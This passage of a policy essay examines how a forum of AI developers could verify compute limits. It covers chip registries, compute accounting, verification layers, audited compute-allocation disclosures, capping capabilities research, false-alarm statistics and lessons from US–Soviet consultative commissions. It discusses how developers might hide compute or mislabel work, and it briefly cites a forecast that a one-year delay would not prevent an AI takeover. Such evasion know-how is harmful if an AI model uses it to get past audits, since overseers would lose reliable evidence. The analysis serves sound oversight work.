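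Al Ramiah and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas a developer can spread one training run over many sites, and a covert site may be difficult to detect. The proposed global registry would record every change of a chip's owner and include checks on buyers.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, already runs part of such a system to help the US government control exports. On 30 November 2026 it announced that specialist cloud providers outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia will visit customers' sites after delivery, according to Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles*. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce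 the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Members of a forum could give the same evidence to a shared auditor, but that evidence would cover only Nvidia's products. Anthropic also runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and AMD, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

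Auditors also need to know who is using a chip, because developers rent much of their compute. For Chinese companies, a US rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives them access to more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre that does not answer questions about its customers is treated as potentially in violation. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China gets roughly a fifth of its compute through such remote access, and doubts that the US Commerce Department will enforce the rule. A forum would need similar customer records from cloud companies, since inspecting only a member's own buildings would miss the compute it rents.

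### Adding up the hours

In compute accounting, a developer records all the compute it controls and how it used each part, so that others can check the total. The auditors have to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation, which they can do without understanding every job.

Suppose an agreement forbids undeclared training runs of 21.6 million chip-hours (10,000 chips for 90 days). Over the same period, the operator of a data centre with 20,000 chips has to account for 43.2 million chip-hours. If auditors confirm jobs worth 41 million, 2.2 million are unexplained, about a tenth of what a forbidden run would take. But a company with ten such sites and the same shortfall at each has 22 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for a forbidden run. An auditor who sees only one site cannot tell whether the company has complied, so someone has to add up the unexplained hours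 from all its sites.

Developers can use distributed training to link distant sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large run, so an agreement that ignores small data centres could miss such a run. A compute limit per run also gives developers a reason to split their work into pieces that each stay below it. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist conclude that cloud companies could probably detect this practice.

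The parties can also make some chips unsuitable for training. During a large run, chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data about how to adjust the model's parameters, whereas chips serving customers mostly send out text. Suppose 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a very slow connection to everything else. They can still serve customers, but they cannot efficiently join a larger run. Scher and Thiergart consider this limit especially promising because engineers could probably impose it with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. However, the owner could no longer switch those chips to training when customer demand fell.

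### Checking what the chips really did

Logs need supporting evidence to be reliable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. For a developer's declared uses, verifiers must confirm that its models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and that the models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires. They must also confirm that the developer has accounted for all use of its known data centres, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

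A verifier can check a declared job by repeating part of it. The developer hands over the code, the data and the results, and the verifier re-runs randomly chosen pieces to see whether the results match. Because this material is valuable, the re-run must happen on machines that both sides trust not to leak it. Scher and Thiergart call that "a tall order" for rival states. Inspectors could instead judge a job by its outward signs, such as how much power the chips draw. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if the developer is trying to deceive the inspectors, though temporary access to the code would help.

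Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts, and arrived at six layers of verification. The layers are largely independent, so a violator who gets past one still faces the others.

| Layer | How it works | How ready it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips start only approved software and log traces of their activity | Some features are already common; using them for verification needs development | The parties may not trust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
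| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips, to compare it with the declared job | Needs development; some versions could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record signs such as power use, and verifiers check that the declared jobs add up to the expected total | Needs development; could fit existing chips | Verifiers need a trusted computer cluster of their own |
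| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready | Success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple forms have precedents | Staff may lie without getting caught |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather information from people, computers and communications | Has precedents; a state may be able to act alone | Other parties cannot easily check the findings |

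Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the first three layers until research on those layers makes substantial progress. Satellite images and public records could supplement all six layers. The report by Baker and colleagues is a working paper without formal peer review, but Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded a year earlier that most of the methods they studied needed years of development, and that physical access could often substitute for the missing technology.

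A forum of companies has no intelligence service, so it would have to begin with whistleblowers, interviews and site visits. Restrictions on whom outside evaluators may talk to, such as those OpenAI has set for Apollo Research, would be especially damaging because they weaken methods available now. However, both reports assume that the violator is a determined state. A US company has fewer ways to cheat, because it would have to deceive its own accountants and cloud suppliers under threat of a lawsuit, so weaker methods may be enough.

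Several teams have since worked on the missing technology. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a way for a cluster's operator to prove that it ran no undeclared jobs. The verifier checks that the operator's claims are consistent and that it could not have tampered with the evidence. The method does not address whether the declared jobs were permitted.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes another design, which combines network taps, repeated computation and physical monitoring. Only a report leaves the secure environment, in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft by the same designer, states that the system depends on reliable chip tracking but does not cover how to do it.

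Scher and Thiergart were especially hopeful about a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and, for example, compare the chip's memory with the declared job. They thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, still found that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. David concluded that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. David is not an expert and relied heavily on AI for the research, but the point about shutdowns is sound, because inspectors can confirm that a building is idle far more easily than they can confirm that it is serving customers and doing no research.

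Cryptography could eventually replace some of this trust. Anthropic and its collaborators have released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a given reply came from a given model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the chunks of text that models process) takes about 17 seconds. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

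With that overhead, a company could not prove every reply, but it could prove a random sample. If an auditor chose one reply in a thousand after the company had committed to its replies, the overhead would be about 7 per cent (72 ÷ 1,000). The proofs would support a claim that certain hours of computing went into serving customers with a named model. They would not reveal what the other chips were doing. Anthropic also does not promise that the working code matches the version whose security its team proved.

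### Reporting how a company divides its compute

The most detailed plan for reporting to the other parties relies on logs and auditors instead of new hardware. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) calls it verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). A company regularly reports how it divides its compute among uses, and an independent auditor checks the report.

The company first sets up a database of all the work its chips do. Every entry lists the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time window, along with other fields that depend on the type of work.

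| Type of work | Who is responsible | What else the company logs |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Owner of the job | Code and datasets; links to jobs and agents that it started, and to any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Model, tokens and transcript; whether the work feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Access key | Model, tokens and transcript; whether the work feeds into training; link to any AI research jobs it launched |
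| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, tokens and transcript; link to the work it monitors |

The company does not log transcripts when it has promised not to keep any of the user's data. It links jobs to one another because AI agents now start experiments themselves. Without these links, an auditor might see a short conversation with a model and miss the large experiment the model launched as a result.

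Next, the company converts the hours of its different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. Reviewers then sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities, partly by hand and partly with AI. Capabilities work includes training better models, producing or filtering data for them, and running experiments to improve algorithms. It also includes any work that benefits both capabilities and safety. Finally, the company estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use.

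An outside auditor then verifies the result. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides this job into two parts. The auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see follows the claimed allocation, and that the company has no hidden compute. In practice, it would have to compare the logs with the chips the company owns or rents, and re-sort some of the jobs itself.

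Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a disclosure every two weeks. It would contain the overall allocation, the method behind it, the conversion rates between chips, the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used.

A sample of 30 would catch large misstatements more reliably than small ones. If a tenth of the supposed non-capabilities compute went into capabilities, the chance that at least one such project appears among the 30 is about 96 per cent (1 − 0.9^30). If the true share is 2 per cent, the chance falls to about 45 per cent. A reader would also have to recognise the project as capabilities work.

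Dean and Larsen think the disclosure should go through a channel that carries penalties for false reports. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and move as soon as possible to financial filings or to regulation with real penalties. They think this would also lead chief executives to check their staff more carefully, to be sure they were not signing something false.

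Anthropic has already published part of this information in such a filing. Before its planned sale of shares, it disclosed compute costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27 per cent went to serving paying customers and at least 66 per cent to training, research and internal use. These percentages are shares of cost, not chip-hours, and Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. An investor can tell from the filing that research takes the largest share, but not how much of that research is on safety and how much is on capabilities.

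### Moving compute away from capabilities research

The disclosures would let companies agree on a limit and show that they are keeping to it. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an invented company that moves most of its capabilities compute to other uses.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the work feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
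| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers (checks for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities total, which includes work for customers that feeds back into training, falls from 66 to 20 per cent, a cut of about 70 per cent. The share for non-capabilities R&D, which includes safety research, nearly triples. The company does not switch off any chips, and it serves more customers and can earn more from them, which makes the plan easier for a business to accept than a pause.

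Others had proposed similar ideas earlier. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the compute a company uses for internal R&D, and finds significant downsides in taxes on tokens, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training. IFP, a US think tank, would move resources only after automated AI research had passed a threshold for severe risk. It suggests two uses for them, one of which is running models and building new applications.

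Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs a system like VCAD, even if the plan does not mention compute. If companies agree to wait before using a new model internally, for example, someone has to check that it is not running on chips the auditors cannot see. This argument is convincing for rules about what companies do in private, but weaker for a rule that only delays public releases, which anyone can see. Lifland also prefers limits on research to limits on training runs alone, because algorithms would otherwise keep improving during a delay and produce a sudden jump when training resumed.

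Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. The term refers to a period in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. They expect a year's delay to be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up more lasting controls. The estimate appears in a copy of the proposal on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Larsen and Dean say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

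Capping the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research does not limit the absolute amount. If the invented company's fleet grew 4.4 times, 15 per cent of the new fleet would equal 66 per cent of the old one, and capabilities research would be back where it started. Growth on that scale is realistic. Anthropic's compute bill rose 3.8 times between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to figures from Tom's Hardware. If chip-hours grew at the same rate, capabilities research under a 15 per cent cap would return to its original number of chip-hours after about 13 months. A forum that wanted a longer slowdown would have to lower the cap as fleets grew or limit total chip-hours as well.

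### How large an error the cap can tolerate

Dean and Larsen themselves judge the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown. A company gains little by misreporting its compute when there is no cap, but under a cap, every job it can report as something other than capabilities work gives it more room for research. Executives might lie, or staff might conspire without their knowledge.

Dean and Larsen worry most about two weaknesses, neither of which requires a deliberate lie. A company may benefit from compute outside its own accounts, or it may classify capabilities work as something else. Staff who know their department is close to its limit will tend to give borderline projects the more convenient label. Dean and Larsen would therefore have companies state explicitly in each report that they are doing neither.

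Dean and Larsen argue that auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under significant pressure. In their summary of those measures, they do not specify what the percentage is a share of. If it means 6 per cent of the reported figure, a company that reports 15 per cent might be using 15.9 per cent, which would hardly matter. If it means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, the true figure could be 21 per cent, or 40 per cent more than the cap allows. Since VCAD expresses everything as a share of total compute, a forum should plan for the larger error until they specify otherwise.

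For a company with a million chips, 6 per cent of total compute is 60,000 chips, enough to complete the forbidden run of 21.6 million chip-hours in 15 days. To be sure that such a company stayed under a true 15 per cent, the forum would have to cap the reported figure at 9 per cent. Honest companies would then give up research that the agreement permits, and those that reported more than 9 per cent might face false alarms.

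An error of 6 percentage points would still leave most of the slowdown intact, because a company that cut the share of its compute going to capabilities from 66 to 21 per cent would have reduced it by about two-thirds. But the error could undermine trust between rivals. If two companies of equal size both report 15 per cent, one of them could be putting 40 per cent more compute into capabilities than the other. The problem gets worse with a stricter cap, and under a cap of 10 per cent, 6 points would be 60 per cent of the allowance.

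### What a forum would hold in common

Companies that report separately can each use a reasonable method and still produce figures that aren't comparable. Suppose a company does its capabilities research on 100,000 new chips and everything else on 300,000 H100s. Capabilities work takes 50 per cent of its compute if it counts each new chip as three H100s, but 40 per cent if it counts each as two. The choice of conversion rate alone changes the result by more than the whole 6 per cent error. A forum could set one table of rates and update it whenever a new chip comes into use.

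"Capabilities" is harder to define. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might make it both safer and more useful, and under their rule all of it would count towards the cap. Companies would have good reason to dispute such cases. A forum could decide them one at a time and publish the decisions, so that companies with similar cases later get the same answer.

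Even the purpose of the monitoring, "pacing", needs a shared definition. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what the term means in practice, so opponents attack plans nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that may not follow. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as moderating the time at which developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. This definition sets a goal but doesn't specify how many chips a company may use next month.

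The members would also have to decide who sees the raw logs, which contain code, customers' conversations and the times at which a company trains its next model. A competitor could profit from all of these. The members could sensibly give the logs to the auditor and share only the totals with one another. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but not essential, so members could begin by reporting to one another in confidence. More detailed reports would give the other members more assurance but would also reveal more secrets.

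Some checks need logs from more than one company. If one developer does its research with a rival's model, the rival logs the work as serving customers. Lifland notes that auditors would have to rule this out. An auditor who sees only one company's logs might not recognise the work as research. A shared auditor could match the two sets of logs without showing either company the other's.

Shared auditors need credentials that all members accept and enough knowledge of data centres and AI research to challenge a company's classification. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. It also reports that one investigation cost $400,000 in tokens, and that OpenAI paid for the credits METR used in its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. A forum could pay such costs from a common fund and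 recognise certified verifiers instead of running its own examinations. Until the certificates exist, it would have to set its own requirements.

Finally, someone has to revise the thresholds as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^24 in two years. A limit still set at 10^25 would then permit a model that takes 4 × 10^25 today. To hold the permitted ability constant, the forum would have to halve the limit every year, and admit or monitor smaller developers as the limit fell.

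Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts meet regularly to update the compute threshold. They point to the European Union's AI Act, which allows the European Commission to update its thresholds without the full approval of Parliament. The panel could use a broad set of capability tests and lower the threshold when a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best. If the new model needed 60 per cent as much compute, for instance, the threshold could fall to 60 per cent of its old value. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a substantial safety margin because such tests are still imprecise.

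OpenAI has proposed a measure that would directly capture improvements in algorithms. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models after pretraining had improved over time, and called on other developers to do the same. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, and perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If a company achieved more with the same chips, its perplexity figures would fall faster. But perplexity after pretraining does not reflect what a model learns in later stages, and the figures are comparable only if all companies test on the same text. A forum could keep that text secret so that no member trains on it.

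## Deciding what to do about a suspected breach

Auditors who compare a developer's logs with its chips will sometimes find hours of use they cannot explain. A hidden training run and a job that an engineer forgot to label can leave the same gap in the records. Baker and colleagues warn that whistleblowers and interviews may also produce evidence that is only suggestive.

### How often an alarm is right

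Suppose that 5 per cent of developers break the rule in any quarter. A check catches 90 per cent of the breaches, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the developers who complied. In 1,000 such checks, 50 involve a breach and the check catches 45 of them. It also flags 47.5 of the 950 compliant developers. The chance that a flagged developer is guilty is therefore

45 ÷ (45 + 47.5) ≈ 49 per cent.

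The figure is low because compliant developers outnumber violators by 19 to 1. If only 1 per cent of developers break the rule, the figure falls to 15 per cent, so most alarms in a forum with few violators will be false. If 5 per cent break it, a forum that checks six developers every quarter should expect about two alarms a year, about one of them false.

A second, independent check with the same error rates flags 40.5 of the 45 violators again, but only about 2.4 of the 47.5 innocent developers. This raises the probability that a developer flagged twice is guilty to about 94 per cent. If the second check finds nothing, the probability drops to about 9 per cent. That is still almost twice the original 5 per cent, so the auditors have some reason to keep watching.

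These results depend on the two checks failing for different reasons. If both rely on the same wrong conversion rate between chips, the second will repeat the first one's mistake. If the second check also flags half of the innocent developers that the first one flagged, the probability of guilt rises only to 63 per cent. Auditors who began with the logs would do better to measure power use next, or to re-run a sample of the jobs.

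Nobody knows how often AI developers commit breaches or how often checks raise false alarms. But as long as breaches are rare and checks are imperfect, a forum that imposes a sanction after one alarm will often punish a company that did nothing wrong. The forum therefore needs to let the developer explain itself and have staff gather other evidence first. It should do this in private, because an accusation can drive away customers and investors before the company is cleared.

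### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union created a body to decide what to do about suspected breaches. Their negotiators agreed on the idea in late 1969, more than two years before they had a treaty to apply it to. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement, which limited the missiles themselves. The two agreements are known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. That December, the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) set up the body. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and supporting staff. They met at least twice a year, usually in Geneva, and either commissioner could call an extra session.

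Under the ABM Treaty, the commission considered questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second category let a government ask about something odd without alleging a violation. The two sides could also volunteer information, agree on how to dismantle weapons, and discuss amendments.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) describes how the United States raised compliance questions in Geneva. US intelligence analysts compared their observations with the treaty text, an interagency group reviewed their findings, and the president decided whether to raise the matter. The US commissioner then told his Soviet counterpart about it, in advance where possible. The two commissioners took turns presiding and had no judge above them. Neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent, although Sidney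 Graybeal, a former US commissioner, testified that this rule gave neither of them a veto over his government.

By July 1979 the United States had raised eight questions and the Soviet Union six. One American question concerned extra missile silos of an unfamiliar design, which the United States saw the Soviets building in 1973. The Interim Agreement banned new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles. The Soviets replied that the silos were hardened launch-control posts. After more discussion and intelligence, the United States concluded that this was true, so a public accusation based on the 1973 evidence would have been wrong. It closed the matter in early 1977.

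Other questions ended differently:

| Suspicion | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A Soviet air-defence radar, part of the SA-5 system, seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles in tests (1973–74) | The Soviets denied testing it for missile defence and said the treaty allowed radars for range safety | The activity stopped a short time later |
| The Soviets had not dismantled 41 old launchers on time (1976) | They admitted it before the United States could ask | They promised to finish by 1 June and to delay sea trials of new submarines until then, and did both |
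| Large shelters over US Minuteman silos might hide forbidden work (from 1973) | The United States said they kept out the weather | It shrank them by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979 |
| The new Soviet SS-19 missile seemed too large for a "light" missile (1975) | The Soviets had never accepted the US definition | Negotiators of the next treaty, SALT II, agreed on a definition |

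In the radar case, the commission never established whether the Soviets had broken the treaty. They may have abandoned a forbidden programme or finished a series of tests. The United States got the compliance it wanted without the Soviets admitting a breach. A public hearing would have made that harder. The missile case shows that discussion cannot fix a rule whose central term the parties never defined. An AI agreement that capped "capabilities" research without defining the term would produce similar disputes.

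Both witnesses at the hearing had reason to describe the commission favourably, because they had led the US side of it and the administration wanted the Senate to approve SALT II. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under President Reagan, later argued that the previous administration had settled its concerns "by accepting what has been done in violation of the treaties". That may be true of the radar case, but not of the silos, where the suspicion was mistaken.

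### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only along its borders and facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help direct a defence of the whole country. In July 1983 a US satellite detected a large interior radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Soviets had been building it for several years, but cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed its detection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across some 2,500 miles of Soviet territory.

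The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* reports that the US commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar broke the treaty. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space. But in an internal note of December 1986, the Soviet official Katayev (1986) conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inward, and added that the Americans had received "numerous explanations" about space. The commission depended on each side giving honest answers or quietly correcting its conduct, and the Soviets did neither. Perle concluded that the commission was a technical forum for ambiguities, whereas the problem was violations.

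The matter moved to more senior officials. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States said it had pressed the Soviets for more than five years, in the commission and through other diplomatic channels. It threatened to declare a material breach and ruled out any new agreement on strategic weapons while the radar stood. The Soviets had stopped construction in October 1987. In July 1988 they offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The foreign ministers discussed several possible solutions, and the State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* favoured letting the Soviets salvage part of their investment for other uses.

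In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty" and that his government would dismantle it. He said that removing it would open the way to an agreement on strategic arms (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). So the American refusal to sign anything new probably achieved more than the meetings in Geneva.

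Shevardnadze also implied that the Soviet military had misled the country's civilian leaders about the radar. A research team could similarly mislead a chief executive by hiding its work from the company's managers. An AI forum should therefore be able to question engineers as well as executives.

### How the commissions ended

The Standing Consultative Commission lost its work in stages. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its strategic forces on the SALT limits, citing Soviet violations. The commission still held a special session that July, at the Soviets' request, to discuss his decision, according to the White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. The last arms limits it oversaw ended when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, although its remit also covered a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war.

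The Bilateral Consultative Commission did similar work for New START, the 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It was to meet at least twice a year in Geneva, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The State Department's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010) explains that the two sides could use it to agree on technical changes to the treaty's protocol, but not to change either side's substantive rights or obligations. For example, the commission's *Agreement Number 2*, reached in February 2012, set how much telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, each side would hand over.

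Under New START, Russia could demonstrate within the treaty's commission how it converted or eliminated a weapon. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) explains that the department's annual report had to list any demonstrated procedure that remained ambiguous. But Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and a two-member commission cannot clarify anything once one member stops taking part. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *New START*.

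### Assurance and exposure

A developer that wants to clear its name may have to show its code, its training schedule or its plans for a new model, and a fuller answer reveals more of its secrets. Governments faced this problem in early 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. On-site inspections could help, but they also gave foreigners a chance to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

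Suppose seismometers record 100 ambiguous tremors a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53 per cent chance, but each extra inspection exposes another site. War on the Rocks points out that three and seven were both political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

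The same article draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this trade-off explains why arms control is so rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the trade-off depends on the technology. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centres fall in between because inspectors can see the building, but the same chips may serve customers, safety research and military programmes.

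War on the Rocks also argues that better monitoring can make the problem worse. An auditor with better software might detect more forbidden training runs, but might also work out from harmless compliance reports how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. The auditor could combine those reports with satellite images, hiring records and publications. Stored data adds to the risk because future software may extract secrets that current software cannot. If developers respond by disclosing less, opponents of the agreement can use the added doubt to demand more monitoring.

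The argument is plausible, but it does not show that exposure must rise, because better software could also give auditors the same confidence from less data. Which effect is stronger depends on who holds the data and what they are allowed to do with it. The article, which imagines an agreement between the United States and China, proposes a design rule called filterability. Monitors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. According to the article, whether this can work against a determined state is conjecture.

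The main technical response is to limit the information that leaves a developer's facilities. In the strictest version that Baker and colleagues describe, a compliance test produces only a yes or a no. A single answer reveals almost nothing about a model, though a long series might reveal a pattern. A failing result also reveals almost nothing about why the developer failed, so an innocent company has to disclose more to explain itself.

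Institutions can respond by asking for further disclosure only from developers under suspicion. In the 1,000 checks above, about 92 raise an alarm and lead to questions. If only those developers face a second check, and only a second alarm leads to an intrusive inspection, inspectors make 43 visits, about two of them to innocent companies. More than 900 checks end with the developer disclosing nothing beyond its ordinary report. A proposal in War on the Rocks would give this work to a jointly run technical secretariat, which would receive narrowly defined records and request further access only when the evidence pointed to a breach.

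### When the parties are companies

The superpowers gathered their own evidence with satellites that passed over each other's territory, and the ABM Treaty forbade them to interfere with such monitoring or deliberately hide from it, as NTI explains. AI developers can't observe their rivals this way and will mostly depend on an auditor whom the suspected company has let in. If the company can shut the auditor out without consequences, its rivals can lose their main source of evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate itself a violation.

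A shared auditor working under published rules has much less to hide than a government relying on its own intelligence. Graybeal warned against letting the Soviets use the commission to find out how much American intelligence could see, and the US side chose its words with that in mind. An auditor would still need to protect whistleblowers, because a question precise enough to answer may reveal which employee raised the concern. The forum's staff could ask about several projects at once to conceal which one prompted the question.

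When one member of a six-member forum accuses another, four remain to weigh the answer, and the forum can continue if one member leaves. But with more members, more people can leak the accusation, and a company might accuse a rival just to slow it down. The forum's staff should therefore decide which accusations have enough evidence to go forward.

Outsiders may also have a stake in the decision. The Soviets had at one stage made dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar conditional on the removal of American radars in Greenland and at Fylingdales in England. Yet when a British member of parliament asked about Krasnoyarsk, the minister replied that the United Kingdom was not a party to the treaty and took no part in the commission, whose proceedings were confidential (Hansard 1986). Hugging Face would have been in a similar position if OpenAI and its rivals had discussed the July breach in a closed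 forum. A fair procedure would let such companies submit evidence and learn the outcome.

Leaks of military secrets are also harder to remedy than leaks of commercial ones. A government that learns a rival's military weaknesses might exploit them in a war, and no court can undo that. A developer can sue a forum or an auditor that leaks its code, so contracts can make some disclosures tolerable. Contracts offer less protection against an engineer who remembers a good idea and later joins a competitor.

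The comparison is weakest on time. The Krasnoyarsk radar was still standing six years after the satellite found it, so the Americans could still ask for its removal. A training run, by contrast, may end within weeks and leave a file that is easy to copy. The silo question took about four years to settle, and in that time an AI developer could finish a forbidden model, use it and replace it several times.

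### A clarification procedure for an AI forum

An AI forum could keep the private questions of the two commissions and add neutral staff and deadlines. One version might work as follows:

1. An auditor or a member sends the staff a written question that states the rule concerned and what someone observed. The staff drop it if there is no evidence behind it.
2. The developer preserves all the relevant logs and answers within seven days. The other members do not yet know about the question.
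3. The staff run a second check, using a different method from the one that raised the alarm.
4. The staff record the matter as explained, corrected or unresolved, and pass only unresolved cases to the members.

Baker and colleagues would also begin by asking for clarification, and they note that studies of arms control have found permanent consultative commissions helpful for this. If doubt remains, they would investigate the particular site, team or activity more closely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, often responds to an ambiguous finding by remeasuring a plant's whole inventory. This is slow and expensive, so a company has good reason to keep tidy records.

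The next step would be more intrusive checks. The tests could return more than a yes or no, and people could examine the developer's declarations directly. Baker and colleagues would have the developer's own employees, who already know the work, do this first, and would let outside verifiers read the code only as a last resort.

In extreme cases the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. This would be very expensive for a company that may be innocent, but waiting is also risky, since a company with enough undeclared chips could finish a forbidden run in about two weeks. A milder precaution would be to leave the chips running but bar the developer from using or releasing the disputed model until the investigation ends.

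The staff should also keep closed cases on file, because repeated alarms may reveal cheating that a single alarm would not. With the error rates above, a compliant developer would trigger alarms in at least three of a year's four quarters only about once in 2,000 years, whereas one that cheated every quarter would do so in 95 per cent of years. These figures again assume that errors are independent, but a badly calibrated power meter could flag the same honest company every time. The file should therefore record the cause of each alarm as well as the result. Baker and colleagues worry that a violator could combine many small, ambiguous breaches into a large one, and they propose partial penalties to deter this.

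Privacy could also let members cover for one another. The US government reduced this risk by telling several congressional committees about any specific understanding it reached in the Standing Consultative Commission. Graybeal favoured secrecy while the two sides were discussing an issue, but thought officials should reconsider afterwards whether to publish the result. An AI forum could tell a regulator in confidence when a case opens and publish a short account when it closes. The account would name the developer only if the staff had confirmed a breach or the developer had refused to answer.

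## Who belongs to the forum: companies, governments or both

A forum can investigate only companies that have joined it or whose governments make them cooperate. Some existing and planned bodies include only companies. In others, a government brings the companies together, or governments are members themselves.

| Membership | What it can see | What it can compel | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
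| Companies only | What members agree to show, possibly including details they would keep from a government | Little, unless members sign enforceable contracts | Rivals who decline or whom the founders do not invite |
| Companies convened by one government | The same, plus whatever the government shares from its intelligence and export records | Nothing at first, but the government can later pass laws | Foreign developers and other governments |
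| Governments and companies together | Incidents and test results from several countries | Each government can bind companies that operate in its territory | Governments that refuse to join |

### Companies on their own

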